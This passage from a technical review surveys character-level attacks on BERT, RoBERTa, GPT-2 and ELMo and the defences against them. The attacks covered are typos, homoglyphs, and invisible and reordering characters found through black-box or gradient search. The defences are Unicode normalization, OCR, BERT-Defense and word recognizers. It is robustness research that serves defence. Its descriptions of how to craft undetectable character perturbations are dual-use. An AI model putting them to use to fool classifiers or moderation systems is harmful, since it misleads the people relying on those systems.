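The last column probably overstates the effect of careless typing. The published algorithm tries possible keyboard typos for the chosen word until one changes the label. If Sun and colleagues also used it for the random words, only the choice of word was random.

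Typos did more harm in questions than in reviews. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by selecting a stretch of text from a given passage, and the F1 score measures how well the selected words overlap with the correct answer. One typo in the question's most influential word lowered BERT's F1 from 88.2 to 45.9, and a typo in a random word lowered it to 60.5. Even a typo in the least influential word lowered it to 67.6, a drop of more than 20 points, compared with about one point for the same kind of typo in a review. This is probably because questions are short, and the model needs most of their words to find the right place in the passage.

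Sun and colleagues also gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot typos in 100 reviews. With one typo per sentence, they noticed it in 15.9 sentences on average when it was in the most influential word and 19.8 when it was in the least influential. With five typos, the averages rose to 18.8 and 41.3. The least influential words are often very common, and a typo in one can stand out immediately, as in "ut's a charming and often affecting journey", even though that typo didn't change BERT's label. The test measured whether people noticed the typos, not whether they understood the sentences.

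### Did the split cause the failure?

Sun and colleagues suspected that BERT had trouble with typos because it split misspelled words into pieces, such as "inspird" into ins, ##pi, ##rd. To test this, they trained two recurrent networks, one with only word vectors and one that also had vectors for groups of letters, then gave both the typos they had created to attack BERT.

| Model | No typo | One typo | Five typos |
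|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 85.4% | 79.0% | 75.8% |
| Word and letter-group vectors | 85.7% | 79.8% | 76.4% |
| BERT | 92.9% | 70.3% | 53.6% |

The search chose typos that hurt BERT, so this comparison does not show that recurrent networks are more robust. Typos chosen to hurt the recurrent network might have hurt it just as much. Pruthi and colleagues ran a new search against each model, so their table is better evidence that a word-level network loses less accuracy. Sun and colleagues conclude that letter groups help, but the advantage after one typo is 0.8 points, or about seven of the 872 sentences, and 0.3 points of it existed before the typo.

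Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, tried changing BERT's tokenizer instead. They were building a WhatsApp system to interview job applicants, who made many typos on their phones. To imitate these typos, they replaced a fixed share of characters with neighbouring keys in both the training and test data. At 5%, "human nature" became "human natuee", and WordPiece split the second word into nat, ##ue, ##e. BERT's F1 on SST fell from 0.89 to 0.80 at 5% noise and to 0.70 at 10%. These error rates are high, since 5% means five typos in a 100-character sentence.

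They then replaced WordPiece with a tokenizer that cuts only at spaces, so that every misspelling became UNK. If pieces such as nat mislead BERT more than a missing word would, this should have helped. On a test of sentence similarity, scored by correlation with human ratings, it did worse at every noise level:

| Characters replaced | WordPiece | Whole words, otherwise UNK |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 | 0.69 |
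| 5% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 15% | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.39 | 0.22 |

This result differs from the adversarial ones, in which UNK protected the word-only model, because random typos aren't chosen to exploit the large choice of inputs that subwords offer. UNK therefore loses its main advantage and still destroys the word. Kumar and colleagues did not pretrain BERT again for the new tokenizer, and much of the gap between the two tokenizers existed before they added any noise. As a share of its clean score, the UNK version kept slightly more than WordPiece at 5% and 15% noise and considerably less at 10% and 20%. Their claim to have found the exact reason for BERT's decline is therefore too strong. Later experiments measure segmentation damage more directly.

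### Why two papers rank insertions differently

Pruthi and colleagues found insertions the most harmful kind of edit, while Sun and colleagues found them the least harmful. These findings can both be right because the attackers had different options. Pruthi and colleagues let the attacker insert any letter between any two adjacent letters of a word and try every result. Sun and colleagues allowed only plausible keyboard slips, such as "applee", which often leave the word's original subword pieces nearly intact.

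Their substitutions could change the first letter, which Pruthi and colleagues always left alone, and could even turn it into a digit, as in "0wn" for "own". WordPiece matches from the front of the word, so changing the first letter can alter every piece.

When edits are random, a type of edit gains no advantage from having more options to search. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, made such edits in randomly chosen words. Insertions hurt BERT's performance less than deletions on all five of their tasks, and less than keyboard substitutions on four of them. The harm Pruthi and colleagues measured from insertions thus seems to come mostly from the number of possible insertions, rather than from an extra letter being especially confusing.

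### Why HotFlip does not carry over

Sun and colleagues used gradients to choose which word to misspell, but they still had to run BERT on the misspellings. HotFlip's shortcut requires an input with a fixed place for each character. BERT's input has places for tokens, so there is a gradient for each token's vector but none for the letters inside the token.

A typo can also change the number of tokens. In *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) give the example of "boston", a single token that becomes bo, ##sf, ##on when an f replaces the t. The gradient at the original token can estimate the effect of substituting another single token, but not the effect of substituting three, which also moves every later word two places to the right. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) say in *Robust Encodings*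 that a standard form of gradient-based adversarial training did not work for BERT because typos change the number of tokens.

The 2022 attack gets around the problem by splitting the target word into at least three pieces before the search begins. It keeps the first and last pieces and uses gradients to look for a new middle piece of similar length and appearance. For example, it can split "dallas" into da, ##ll and ##as, then replace ##ll with ##11 to get "da11as". The model's own tokenizer will split the finished word again and may choose different pieces. To make this less likely, the attack makes the outer pieces as long as possible. It worked against both BERT and RoBERTa.

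A computer can try every possible single typo in a sentence, so the missing shortcut is only an inconvenience in that case. With more typos, trying every combination becomes impossible. Jones and colleagues allowed one edit in every word, again leaving the first and last letters unchanged, and under those rules "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants. Their search tested only a tiny fraction of each text's variants, yet it lowered BERT's average accuracy over six tasks from 86.2% to 6.6%. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 8.7%.

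Query-based attacks remained competitive. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) still described gradient methods as hard to adapt to characters. Their query-based attack, Charmer, had a success rate against BERT on film reviews 4.84 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier attack.

The name HotFlip can also cause confusion in later work. *TextAttack* (2020), a widely used software library of attacks, includes a HotFlip recipe that replaces up to two whole words with similar ones, so the recipe's success rates do not measure the effect of typos.

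### RoBERTa

RoBERTa never receives UNK, and its larger training text was more likely to contain any given misspelling. Whether this helped depends on the experiment. Moradi and Samwald fine-tuned the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on clean text and tested them on text with character changes. The table shows the average number of points lost when each text had at most one change. ELMo, an older pretrained model, builds its word vectors from characters.

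| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions | 15.8 | 17.1 | 8.8 |
| Sentiment | 17.4 | 18.4 | 11.2 |
| Finding names | 12.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 |
| Sentence similarity | 9.8 | 10.4 | 9.2 |
| Question answering | 12.2 | 13.4 | 7.8 |

RoBERTa's scores fell slightly more than BERT's on every task, but they usually stayed higher because they had started higher. ELMo's scores fell the least but were the lowest on clean text.

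These losses are hard to reconcile with Adv-BERT, where a typo in a random word lowered BERT's score on film reviews by 7 points, even though a search had probably picked the typo. A purely random typo should do less damage than that, but the loss here is more than twice as large. The averages also include changes of letter case and common misspellings, but without those two BERT still loses about 15 points on sentiment. Moradi and Samwald used a larger, case-sensitive BERT, which may explain some of the difference.

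Common misspellings did the most damage. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) cites losses for RoBERTa of 33 percentage points on question classification and 30 on sentiment, both from replacing words with misspellings from a Wikipedia list. The other six types of change cost RoBERTa between 12 and 17 points on question classification. Some texts may have received several misspellings at once. In one published example, RoBERTa classified a question about the length of Alaska's coastline as asking for a distance, but classified it as asking for a state when the text read "lenght" and "caostline".

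In a follow-up also titled *Noisy Text Data*, Bagla, Kumar and colleagues (2021) reported a more favourable result for RoBERTa. They used the same keyboard noise as Kumar and colleagues and again added it to both the training and test data.

| Dataset | BERT, clean | BERT, 10% noise | RoBERTa, clean | RoBERTa, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.938 | 0.882 | 0.947 | 0.905 |
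| SST film reviews | 0.918 | 0.847 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.896 | 0.624 | 0.906 | 0.761 |
| SQuAD 2.0 questions | 71.8 | 55.2 | 82.4 | 68.6 |
| Names in news text | 94.5 | 85.0 | 96.1 | 91.2 |

RoBERTa lost less than BERT on all five datasets at this noise level, although BERT moved slightly ahead on SST at 20% noise and above. The training data may explain the disagreement with Moradi and Samwald. A model that sees typos during fine-tuning can learn to handle them, and RoBERTa may have learned this better.

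The exact scores here also call for some caution, because BERT's F1 at 10% noise on IMDB was 0.62 in the 2020 paper and 0.88 in the 2021 paper. The two papers share two authors and used the same version of BERT and the same method of adding noise, but Bagla and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Adversarial attacks fooled BERT and RoBERTa about equally often. In *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of attacks on text classifiers, they succeeded 63% of the time against BERT and 66% against RoBERTa, though these totals include attacks that replace whole words. DeepWordBug, run through TextAttack, succeeded in 74% to 99% of cases depending on the dataset, and TextBugger, run through another library, in 54% to 97%. Neither range measures the effect of a single typo. TextAttack's DeepWordBug recipe allows an edit distance of up to 30, and in TCAB it altered about a fifth of the words.

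A more capable model may even be at a disadvantage. In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (2021), Zhang, Pan and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and two other models on eight kinds of changes to text. The more easily a model learned to detect a kind of change, the worse it was at ignoring that change.

### GPT-2

There is little evidence on GPT-2. Moradi and Samwald mention it in their introduction but did not test it, and the searches for a single adversarial typo described above all targeted other models. *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (2023), by Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 themselves, but used versions of BERT-base from a public library that were already fine-tuned for the same tasks. They then replaced each character of the test data with a probability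 of 10%. At that rate, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one error.

They measured how much of its clean score each model kept on noisy text, and ranked GPT-2 as more robust than BERT. But GPT-2 had lower clean scores, so keeping a larger share does not always mean a higher noisy score. The noisy scores below are approximate, calculated by multiplying each clean score by the published share.

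| Task | BERT, clean | BERT, noisy | GPT-2, clean | GPT-2, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

The models did equally well on film reviews, while GPT-2 did better on duplicate questions and BERT on sentence similarity. By far the largest difference is on paraphrases, where GPT-2 kept 97% of its score and BERT only 43%, but this may have little to do with understanding misspelled text. About two thirds of the pairs in that dataset are paraphrases, so always answering "yes" would score roughly 0.67, close to GPT-2's results with and without noise. Always answering "no" would score roughly 0.33, close to BERT's result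 with noise. GPT-2 may have kept its score because it mostly answered "yes" from the start, while the typos may have made BERT answer "no" for nearly every pair.

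## Look-alike and invisible characters, from 2019

A careful reader can usually find a typo, but not a Cyrillic а in place of the Latin a in "great", because most fonts draw the two letters alike. The tokenizer still receives a different character code. TextBugger's look-alikes, such as a 1 for an l, fall in between, since a careful reader can notice some of them.

The trick is older than pretrained language models. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) traces it to July 2000, when scammers used the address paypaI.com, with a capital I in place of the final l in "paypal", to collect passwords.

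### A Cyrillic letter in two tokenizers

According to TensorFlow's documentation, the tokenizer for uncased BERT lower-cases a text and removes its accents before WordPiece splits it. To remove the accents, it first applies a Unicode procedure called NFD, which separates an accented letter into the plain letter and an accent mark. Apache OpenNLP's documentation adds that BERT's original code strips accents by default whenever it lower-cases, and that cased models must not use the lower-casing variant.

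In "greát", NFD separates the á into an a and an accent, the next step deletes the accent, and WordPiece receives "great". A Cyrillic а passes through all three steps unchanged because it is already lower case, has no accent, and is a separate letter in Unicode rather than a variant of the Latin a.

WordPiece therefore can't match "great", and the first token can't extend beyond "gre". If the vocabulary contains the Cyrillic letter as an inner piece, the result is something like gre, ##а, ##t. If it doesn't, the whole word becomes UNK. TensorFlow's tokenizer also replaces the whole word with UNK by default, but it has an option to split off the unknown character and keep the rest.

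In byte-level BPE, replacing the a in "great" with the Cyrillic а lengthens the word from five bytes to six, and the merges that joined the a to its neighbours no longer apply. The tokenizer may join the two new bytes into one token if they often occurred together in its training text. Even then, the word probably becomes three or more tokens, though never UNK.

Byte-level BPE doesn't strip accents, and á takes two bytes. An accent that uncased BERT discards can therefore break a word into smaller pieces in RoBERTa or GPT-2.

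### VIPER and its human readers

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, measured the effect of such changes with a program called VIPER. It replaces each character of a text with a similar-looking one with probability p. VIPER never queries the model or picks out important words, so its changes resemble random typos more than adversarial ones. It can choose replacements in three ways:

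- The easy list has one replacement per letter, with a mark above or below it, such as ĉ for c.
- The description list uses the official Unicode names. The name "Latin small letter a with grave", for example, makes à a replacement for a.
- The image list compares pixels, and sometimes turns one letter into another, such as h into b.

Six people tried to restore the original sentences. They reproduced 75% of the sentences altered with the easy list without a mistake, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered ones. They sometimes made copying errors, particularly with quotation marks. Even when VIPER used the harder lists and replaced each character with a probability of 80%, they recovered at least 93% of all characters on average.

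The models did far worse. Eger and colleagues tested a character-level network that converts spelling into pronunciation, and networks built on a version of ELMo for three other tasks. They reported each score as a share of the score on clean text. With the description list and p at 10%, the pronunciation network lost 40%. With p at 40%, three programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on all fell below 60% of their clean scores. The toxic-comment classifier lost 30% only when p reached 90%, which makes it seem the most robust. But it was scored by AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, so a 30% loss removed more than half of its advantage over guessing.

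The easy list harmed the models about as much as the description list, although people found it much easier to read. This makes sense if a model has no information about what characters look like. The ELMo network learned a separate vector for each of 30,000 characters, and the vectors nearest to that of "e" belonged mostly to unrelated characters, many of them Chinese. The network therefore represented ê as about as different from a plain e as a barely recognizable one was.

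### RoBERTa on the 2020 benchmark

None of those models used subword tokens. *From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) ran a similar test on RoBERTa, using ten kinds of character changes that mostly leave text readable to people. One of the three tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. RoBERTa was 90.4% accurate on unaltered sentence pairs, compared with about 33% for always giving the same answer.

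| Kind of change | Low level | Medium level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 53.1% | 35.3% | 34.4% |
| Inserted symbols, such as "h}ar}m}less" | 76.0% | 52.3% | 34.7% |
| Keyboard typos | 76.9% | 60.2% | 44.2% |
| Phonetic spellings | 87.4% | 84.8% | 82.8% |

The levels are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. For look-alikes, the level sets both the share of words altered and the chance that each letter in those words is replaced. By this description, the low level changes only about 4% of characters, yet RoBERTa's score fell by 37 points.

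Eger and Benz warn against comparing the rows too directly, since the same level can mean different amounts of change in different rows. The phonetic row is especially hard to interpret because many of the replacements were identical to the original word. Its high scores therefore don't show that RoBERTa can handle phonetic spelling.

They attribute the damage from look-alikes and inserted symbols partly to RoBERTa splitting words at unfamiliar characters. This produces more tokens, so a long text may exceed the model's limit and lose its ending. They also mention a high out-of-vocabulary rate. Since RoBERTa's tokenizer can encode any text without UNK, this presumably means that altered words lose their usual tokens. The experiment did not separate the effect of the new split from that of the unfamiliar characters themselves.

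Training on altered text helped more at low levels of change than at high ones. When Eger and Benz trained RoBERTa on all the other kinds of change, its accuracy on sentence pairs with look-alikes rose from 53.1% to 70.8% at the low level, but only from 34.4% to 40.2% at the high level. Accuracy at the high level stayed low even when the training included look-alikes. In labelling nouns and verbs, a model trained on look-alikes alone scored 31.4% at that level, compared with 22.4% without that training and about 97% on clean text.

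### Changes that nobody can see

VIPER's replacements are readable, but most are visible. Boucher and colleagues used only changes that an average reader would not notice. These fell into four classes: homoglyphs, invisible characters, control characters that make the display order differ from the stored order, and control characters that delete text from the display but leave it in the file. In all four, the model's input differs from the text on the screen.

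The attack has black-box access to the model. It starts with 32 random alterations of a text, then combines and modifies them for up to ten rounds, keeping those that move the output furthest in the desired direction. It makes up to five changes per text. A longer search would probably find more effective alterations, so the results understate what an attacker could do.

In one example, RoBERTa assigned a 99.8% probability to a contradiction between "Oh, what a fool I feel!" and "I am beyond proud". After the attack added five invisible characters to the first sentence, that probability fell to 0.3%. Across 500 sentence pairs, a single change lowered RoBERTa's accuracy considerably.

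Boucher and colleagues also tried to force the model to give a particular answer. With five changes, they succeeded in up to 80.0% of cases, or 79.6% when the attacker received only the label, without probabilities. About a third of the attempts would have succeeded on unaltered text, because the attack aimed for each of the three possible answers in turn. The same kind of attack on a BERT model that finds names in news text succeeded up to 90.2% of the time, but there an attempt counted as a success if any token in the sentence received the chosen label.

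Being invisible cost the attacker little. With ten changes allowed, the hidden changes fooled RoBERTa about as often as DeepWordBug and TextBugger did.

Invisible characters affected RoBERTa but had no effect on BERT or DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the tokenizer ignores these characters or that the models learned about them in training. The first explanation fits the pattern better, since BERT and DistilBERT share a tokenizer and RoBERTa uses a different one. If it is right, byte-level BPE can be a disadvantage here because it can encode any character, including those that a model would do better without.

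### Newer language models

Large language models can often work out which character a homoglyph stands for. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* describes a 2026 attempt to write exam questions that people can read but chatbots cannot. Many homoglyphs failed because the most popular models recognized them and substituted the original character. Others worked, including a version of the digit 7 that people could read easily but Google's Gemini could not identify.

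The exam questions used only homoglyphs that the models had already failed on, so the results can't show how often an arbitrary homoglyph would cause an error. The selection test also asked the models about each homoglyph directly, whereas in a full sentence the surrounding words might help a model infer a letter it doesn't recognize. They would help less with a digit in a calculation.

### What Unicode normalization misses

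The easiest defence is to clean the text before it reaches the tokenizer. This works well against three of the four classes of attack in *Bad Characters*, since a program can usually remove invisible characters, put the stored text into its display order, and carry out any encoded deletions. However, some applications need the invisible characters, and Boucher and colleagues consider the fourth class, homoglyphs, perhaps the hardest to defend against.

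Unicode has its own procedures for converting equivalent characters to a common form. *Data interference* (2025), a study of errors in text collections, explains that these procedures rely on two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent characters should always look and behave the same. For example, é can be encoded as one character or as an e followed by an accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser, covering characters with the same abstract meaning but a different appearance or behaviour, such as the full-width ａ in East Asian fonts and the ordinary a.

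Unicode has four normalization forms. NFC combines letters and accents, while NFD separates them, and both use only canonical equivalence. NFKC and NFKD do the same but also replace compatible characters, so NFKC would turn a full-width ａ into an ordinary one. None of the four changes the Cyrillic а, because Unicode doesn't consider it equivalent to the Latin a in either sense. They also wouldn't correct paypaI.com, which contains only ordinary English letters. BERT's lower-casing would turn that into "paypai", which makes the substitution visible.

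A table of confusable characters can fill part of this gap. The Unicode Consortium publishes one list of characters that should look the same and another of characters that people are likely to confuse. A program can use such a list to replace each unusual character with its common counterpart. Boucher and colleagues chose their homoglyphs from the Consortium's lists, so a defender with the same lists could in principle reverse those substitutions. But fonts differ, and Boucher and colleagues call building a good mapping for all of Unicode a daunting task.

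Using any such table also means assuming which alphabet the writer meant. The Russian word "сор" (litter) consists entirely of letters with Latin look-alikes, so a program that converts them to Latin produces "cop". Stripping accents does similar damage by turning the German "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already). Google's later multilingual version of BERT leaves out lower-casing, accent stripping and Unicode normalization.

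A program could convert only words that mix alphabets, which would leave "сор" alone. But it would miss an English word made entirely of Cyrillic look-alikes, and it would need to know which alphabet a mixed word belongs to. The problem arises even without an attacker. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) counts 359 homoglyph errors in its test set of machine-read text in Uzbek, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic. Always converting to Latin would fix some of these words and ruin others.

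### Using the shape of the characters

Eger and colleagues tried to give their models the visual information that people have. They drew each character as an image of 24 by 24 pixels and used the 576 brightness values as its vector, so that similar-looking characters have similar vectors. This helped the pronunciation network considerably, but it made the results slightly worse for labelling nouns and verbs and for grouping words into phrases. Eger and colleagues suspect that the later layers of ELMo weakened this visual information.

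The image vectors worked better when combined with training on altered text. With half the characters replaced, training alone improved the labelling of nouns and verbs by about 12 percentage points, measured as a share of the score on unaltered text. Combining the two improved it by about 20 points.

They also tried a simple rule that replaces every non-standard character with the standard letter or punctuation mark it most resembles. On the easy list, this restored scores almost to their level on clean text. It did less well on the description list, where combining training with image vectors worked better on every task except toxic comments. The rule slightly lowered scores on clean text because it corrupted the few foreign words that appear even in English. It would corrupt nearly all of a text written mostly in another alphabet.

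Boucher and colleagues went further and converted the whole text into an image, then used optical character recognition (OCR) to read it back, so that the model received what a person would see on the screen. In a test on a translation system, this defence stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used homoglyphs. It also lowered translation quality on unaltered text by 6.2%, because OCR sometimes misreads ordinary letters. They had tuned the OCR program to the font used for the images, which made the test conditions favourable. A multilingual system would need OCR that can read every alphabet its users write in.

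### BERT-Defense

Another approach is to guess the intended word from both its shape and its context. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, built a corrector that does this without training on altered text:

1. Compare each word of the damaged text with the pieces in BERT's vocabulary. The fewer edits a piece needs to match, the higher its probability. This step also considers different ways to divide a word, in case a space is missing.
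2. Hide one position at a time and let BERT estimate from the context which pieces would fit there. Multiply these probabilities by those from step 1, and repeat until every position has had about two turns.
3. If several ways to divide the words remain, use GPT, an earlier model than GPT-2, to help choose the most plausible sentence.

A specialized version makes some edits cheaper. To replace a character with one whose image matches it with similarity S, it charges

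$$\text{cost} = \max(0, \min(1, 3(0.8 - S))).$$

An identical-looking Cyrillic а has a similarity of 1, so changing it back to a Latin a counts as zero edits. At a similarity of 0.6, the change counts as 0.6 of an edit, and below about 0.47 it counts as a full edit. The specialized version also has rules for shuffled letters, missing vowels and repeated symbols, all of which occur in the 2020 benchmark. Its results are therefore weaker evidence of how well it handles attacks that its designers did not expect.

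Keller and colleagues altered 400 sentences in various ways, using a modified version of the benchmark and VIPER's description list for the look-alikes. They then counted the character edits that still separated each corrected sentence from the original. For comparison, they ran an ordinary spellchecker and the word recognizer of Pruthi and colleagues, which predicts the intended words from misspelled ones.

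| Kind of change | Spellchecker | Pruthi and colleagues | BERT-Defense, general | BERT-Defense, specialized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 8.5 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Inserted symbols | 3.1 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 2.8 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Two random kinds at once | 12.0 | 13.9 | 11.5 | 6.7 |

Pruthi and colleagues had trained their recognizer on insertions, deletions, swaps and keyboard typos, so its poor result on look-alikes is unsurprising. But it also did worse than the spellchecker on keyboard typos, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only reason. The recognizer also introduced the most errors into clean sentences, and BERT-Defense introduced slightly more than the spellchecker.

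The specialized version restored sentences about as well as 27 crowd workers. It took about 8 seconds per sentence, compared with 1.3 for the spellchecker and 0.1 for the recognizer. As described, it works only for English, because it compares characters with the 26 letters and ten digits and chooses words from BERT's English vocabulary.

Keller and colleagues measured how well the correctors restored sentences, not whether a classifier then gave the right label, which it may do even when a few words are garbled. When BERT-Defense fails, it tends to produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning. For example, the general version turned a badly damaged headline that originally began "china gives us regulators access" into "haine gave us regulators space to turn us over". The spellchecker also got "regulators" right, but it left more obvious nonsense, so a person checking its output would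 have known that something was wrong.

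## Spelling correctors placed before the model, from 2019

If typos mislead a classifier, a program could correct them before the classifier receives the text. Li and colleagues tried this with Microsoft Azure's context-aware spelling checker. The checker cut TextBugger's success rate on Google's Perspective from 60.1% to 35.6%. It helped IBM's toxicity classifier most (from 61.8% to 14.8%) and Aylien's least (from 68.4% to 42.7%). On long film reviews, TextBugger had reversed every correct label from Amazon and Microsoft. With the checker in place, it still succeeded 20.8% of the time against Amazon and 32.2% against Microsoft.

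The checker reversed fewer than one in ten of TextBugger's word replacements, because replacing "awful" with "terrible", for example, introduces no spelling mistake. But it also corrected fewer than 40% of the swapped letters in the toxic comments aimed at Perspective and Aylien. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could use more of the changes that the checker doesn't correct. They appear to have corrected the texts only after the attack finished, so an attacker who could query the corrected service would probably do better than these figures suggest.

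### Recognizing words by their outer letters

Pruthi and colleagues built a corrector for this purpose and tested it together with the classifier, using the exhaustive search that had halved BERT's accuracy. Their word recognizer, based on a 2017 design by Sakaguchi and colleagues, describes each word with three lists of numbers. The first marks the word's first letter, the second marks its last letter, and the third counts the letters in between without recording their order. For "beautiful", the first list marks b, the second marks l, and the third counts two u's and one each of e, a, t, i and f.

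"Beuatiful" produces the same three lists as "beautiful", so swapping inner letters has no effect on the recognizer. Deleting, inserting or replacing an inner letter changes only one or two of the counts. A recurrent network processes the lists for the whole sentence in both directions and predicts the intended word at each position. It learns from film reviews to which a program has added random typos.

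The recognizer can output only the 10,000 words in its vocabulary, but its training reviews contain more than 16,000 different words. For anything else it predicts UNK, and Pruthi and colleagues tried three fallbacks for these cases:

- Pass-through gives the classifier the word exactly as the user typed it.
- The neutral fallback replaces the word with "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
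- The background fallback uses a second recognizer with a vocabulary of 78,470 words, trained on a larger collection of film reviews.

They compared these with After the Deadline, the best free spelling checker they found, and with two ways of training BERT on typos. Data augmentation adds a randomly misspelled copy of each training review. Adversarial training adds misspelled reviews that the current model gets wrong, then repeats this with the updated model until its accuracy under attack stops improving.

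| Defence for BERT | No edit | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Data augmentation | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recognizer, pass-through | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recognizer, background | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recognizer, neutral | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

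Correcting the text worked far better than training on typos. BERT did slightly worse with data augmentation than with no defence. Pruthi and colleagues observed that the retrained models had low training error but failed when the attacker misspelled words that had not been misspelled in the training data. The recognizer's task is easier to learn because each training sentence includes the correct form of every misspelled word, while BERT receives only one label for the whole review.

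With the neutral fallback, BERT's accuracy was 88.3% whether the attacker swapped no letters, one pair or two pairs. Insertions remained the most harmful edit, but accuracy under them rose from 46.2% to 78.0%.

### Why the most accurate recognizer was not the most robust

Pruthi and colleagues measured what share of words each recognizer got wrong when every eligible word in a review had a typo. The error rate was lowest with the background fallback, at 6.9%, followed by pass-through at 10.2% and the neutral fallback at 10.6%. Yet BERT was more robust with the neutral fallback than with the background fallback.

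They explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity, the number of distinct inputs an attacker can still produce for the classifier through the corrector, divided by the number of edits tried. If W is the recognizer, V converts its output into the classifier's input, and s′₁ to s′ₙ are n misspelled versions of a sentence s, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\text{number of distinct values among } V(W(s'_1)),\dots,V(W(s'_n))}{n}\right],$$

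where the expectation is an average over sentences.

Suppose an attacker tries five misspellings of "tedious" and the recognizer predicts UNK for three of them. The table gives invented examples of what BERT might then receive with each fallback.

| Typed word | Pass-through | Neutral | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| tediuos | tedious | tedious | tedious |
| tedous | tedious | tedious | tedious |
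| tediohs | tediohs | a | tedious |
| tefious | tefious | a | tenuous |
| tedxious | tedxious | a | tenacious |
| Distinct inputs | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% | 60% |

The background fallback restores the most words, but its mistakes let the attacker choose between two other real words, and "tenacious" might make the review look positive. With the neutral fallback, the attacker can only remove "tedious" from the review. Pass-through gives BERT a new string for every unrecognized typo. A word-level classifier would turn all three of those strings into UNK, so the sensitivity of pass-through would be only 40% for that classifier.

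The measured values follow the same pattern. Without a defence, the word-only classifier was 58.6% accurate after one edit.

| Fallback | Words wrong | Sensitivity, BERT | Accuracy, BERT | Sensitivity, word-only | Accuracy, word-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% | 11.3% | 63.2% |
| Background | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% | 13.1% | 59.6% |
| Neutral | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% | 11.3% | 63.2% |

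The recognizer that made the fewest mistakes gave the word-only classifier almost no protection. For BERT, the background fallback did better than pass-through, which had a higher error rate and twice the sensitivity. Three fallbacks are few to base a general rule on. The accuracies of the defended BERT models are all multiples of half a point, which would fit a test on 200 reviews. If so, the background and neutral fallbacks differ by only four reviews.

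Sensitivity also can't be compared between kinds of edit, because its minimum is 1/n and a word allows far fewer swaps than insertions. With the neutral fallback, sensitivity was 17.5% for swaps and 0.8% for insertions, although swaps did no damage and insertions did the most.

### What correction cost on clean text

A recognizer can also change words that were right to begin with. The neutral fallback lowered BERT's accuracy on unedited film reviews from 90.3% to 88.3%. On MRPC, the paraphrase task with sentence pairs from the news, the cost was higher:

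| Defence for BERT on MRPC | No edit | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 60.0% | 31.0% |
| After the Deadline | 89.9% | 75.8% | 61.6% |
| Recognizer, pass-through | 89.0% | 84.5% | 81.5% |
| Recognizer, neutral | 84.0% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The neutral fallback replaced some correctly spelled names with "a". Two news sentences may differ only in whom they are about, so losing the names can make them look like paraphrases. Pass-through kept the names and was at least as good on this task. It did not reduce performance on clean text and did slightly better after one edit. With 200 pairs, a difference of two points is only four pairs.

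### Correctors built on language models

"Thaught" could be a misspelling of "taught" or "thought", and only the rest of the sentence shows which. Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig (2020), in *NeuSpell*, compared ten correctors, several of which use pretrained models to draw on context. One is BERT fine-tuned to predict the correct form of each word, and another adds ELMo vectors to the recognizer of Sakaguchi and colleagues. The main test used nearly 70,000 real spelling mistakes, mostly from essays by people learning English.

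| Corrector | Misspellings corrected | Time per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Aspell | 48.7% | 7.3 ms |
| JamSpell | 68.9% | 2.6 ms |
| Recognizer | 76.7% | 2.8 ms |
| BERT | 79.1% | 7.1 ms |
| Recognizer with ELMo | 79.8% | 15.8 ms |

(Aspell and JamSpell, two existing spelling checkers, ran on an ordinary processor and the others on a graphics card.)

Context helped more with ambiguous mistakes. On 322 sentences that each contained a misspelling with at least two plausible corrections, BERT corrected 72.1%, the recognizer 65.9% and Aspell 18.9%. The commercial service Grammarly scored 71.4% in July 2020.

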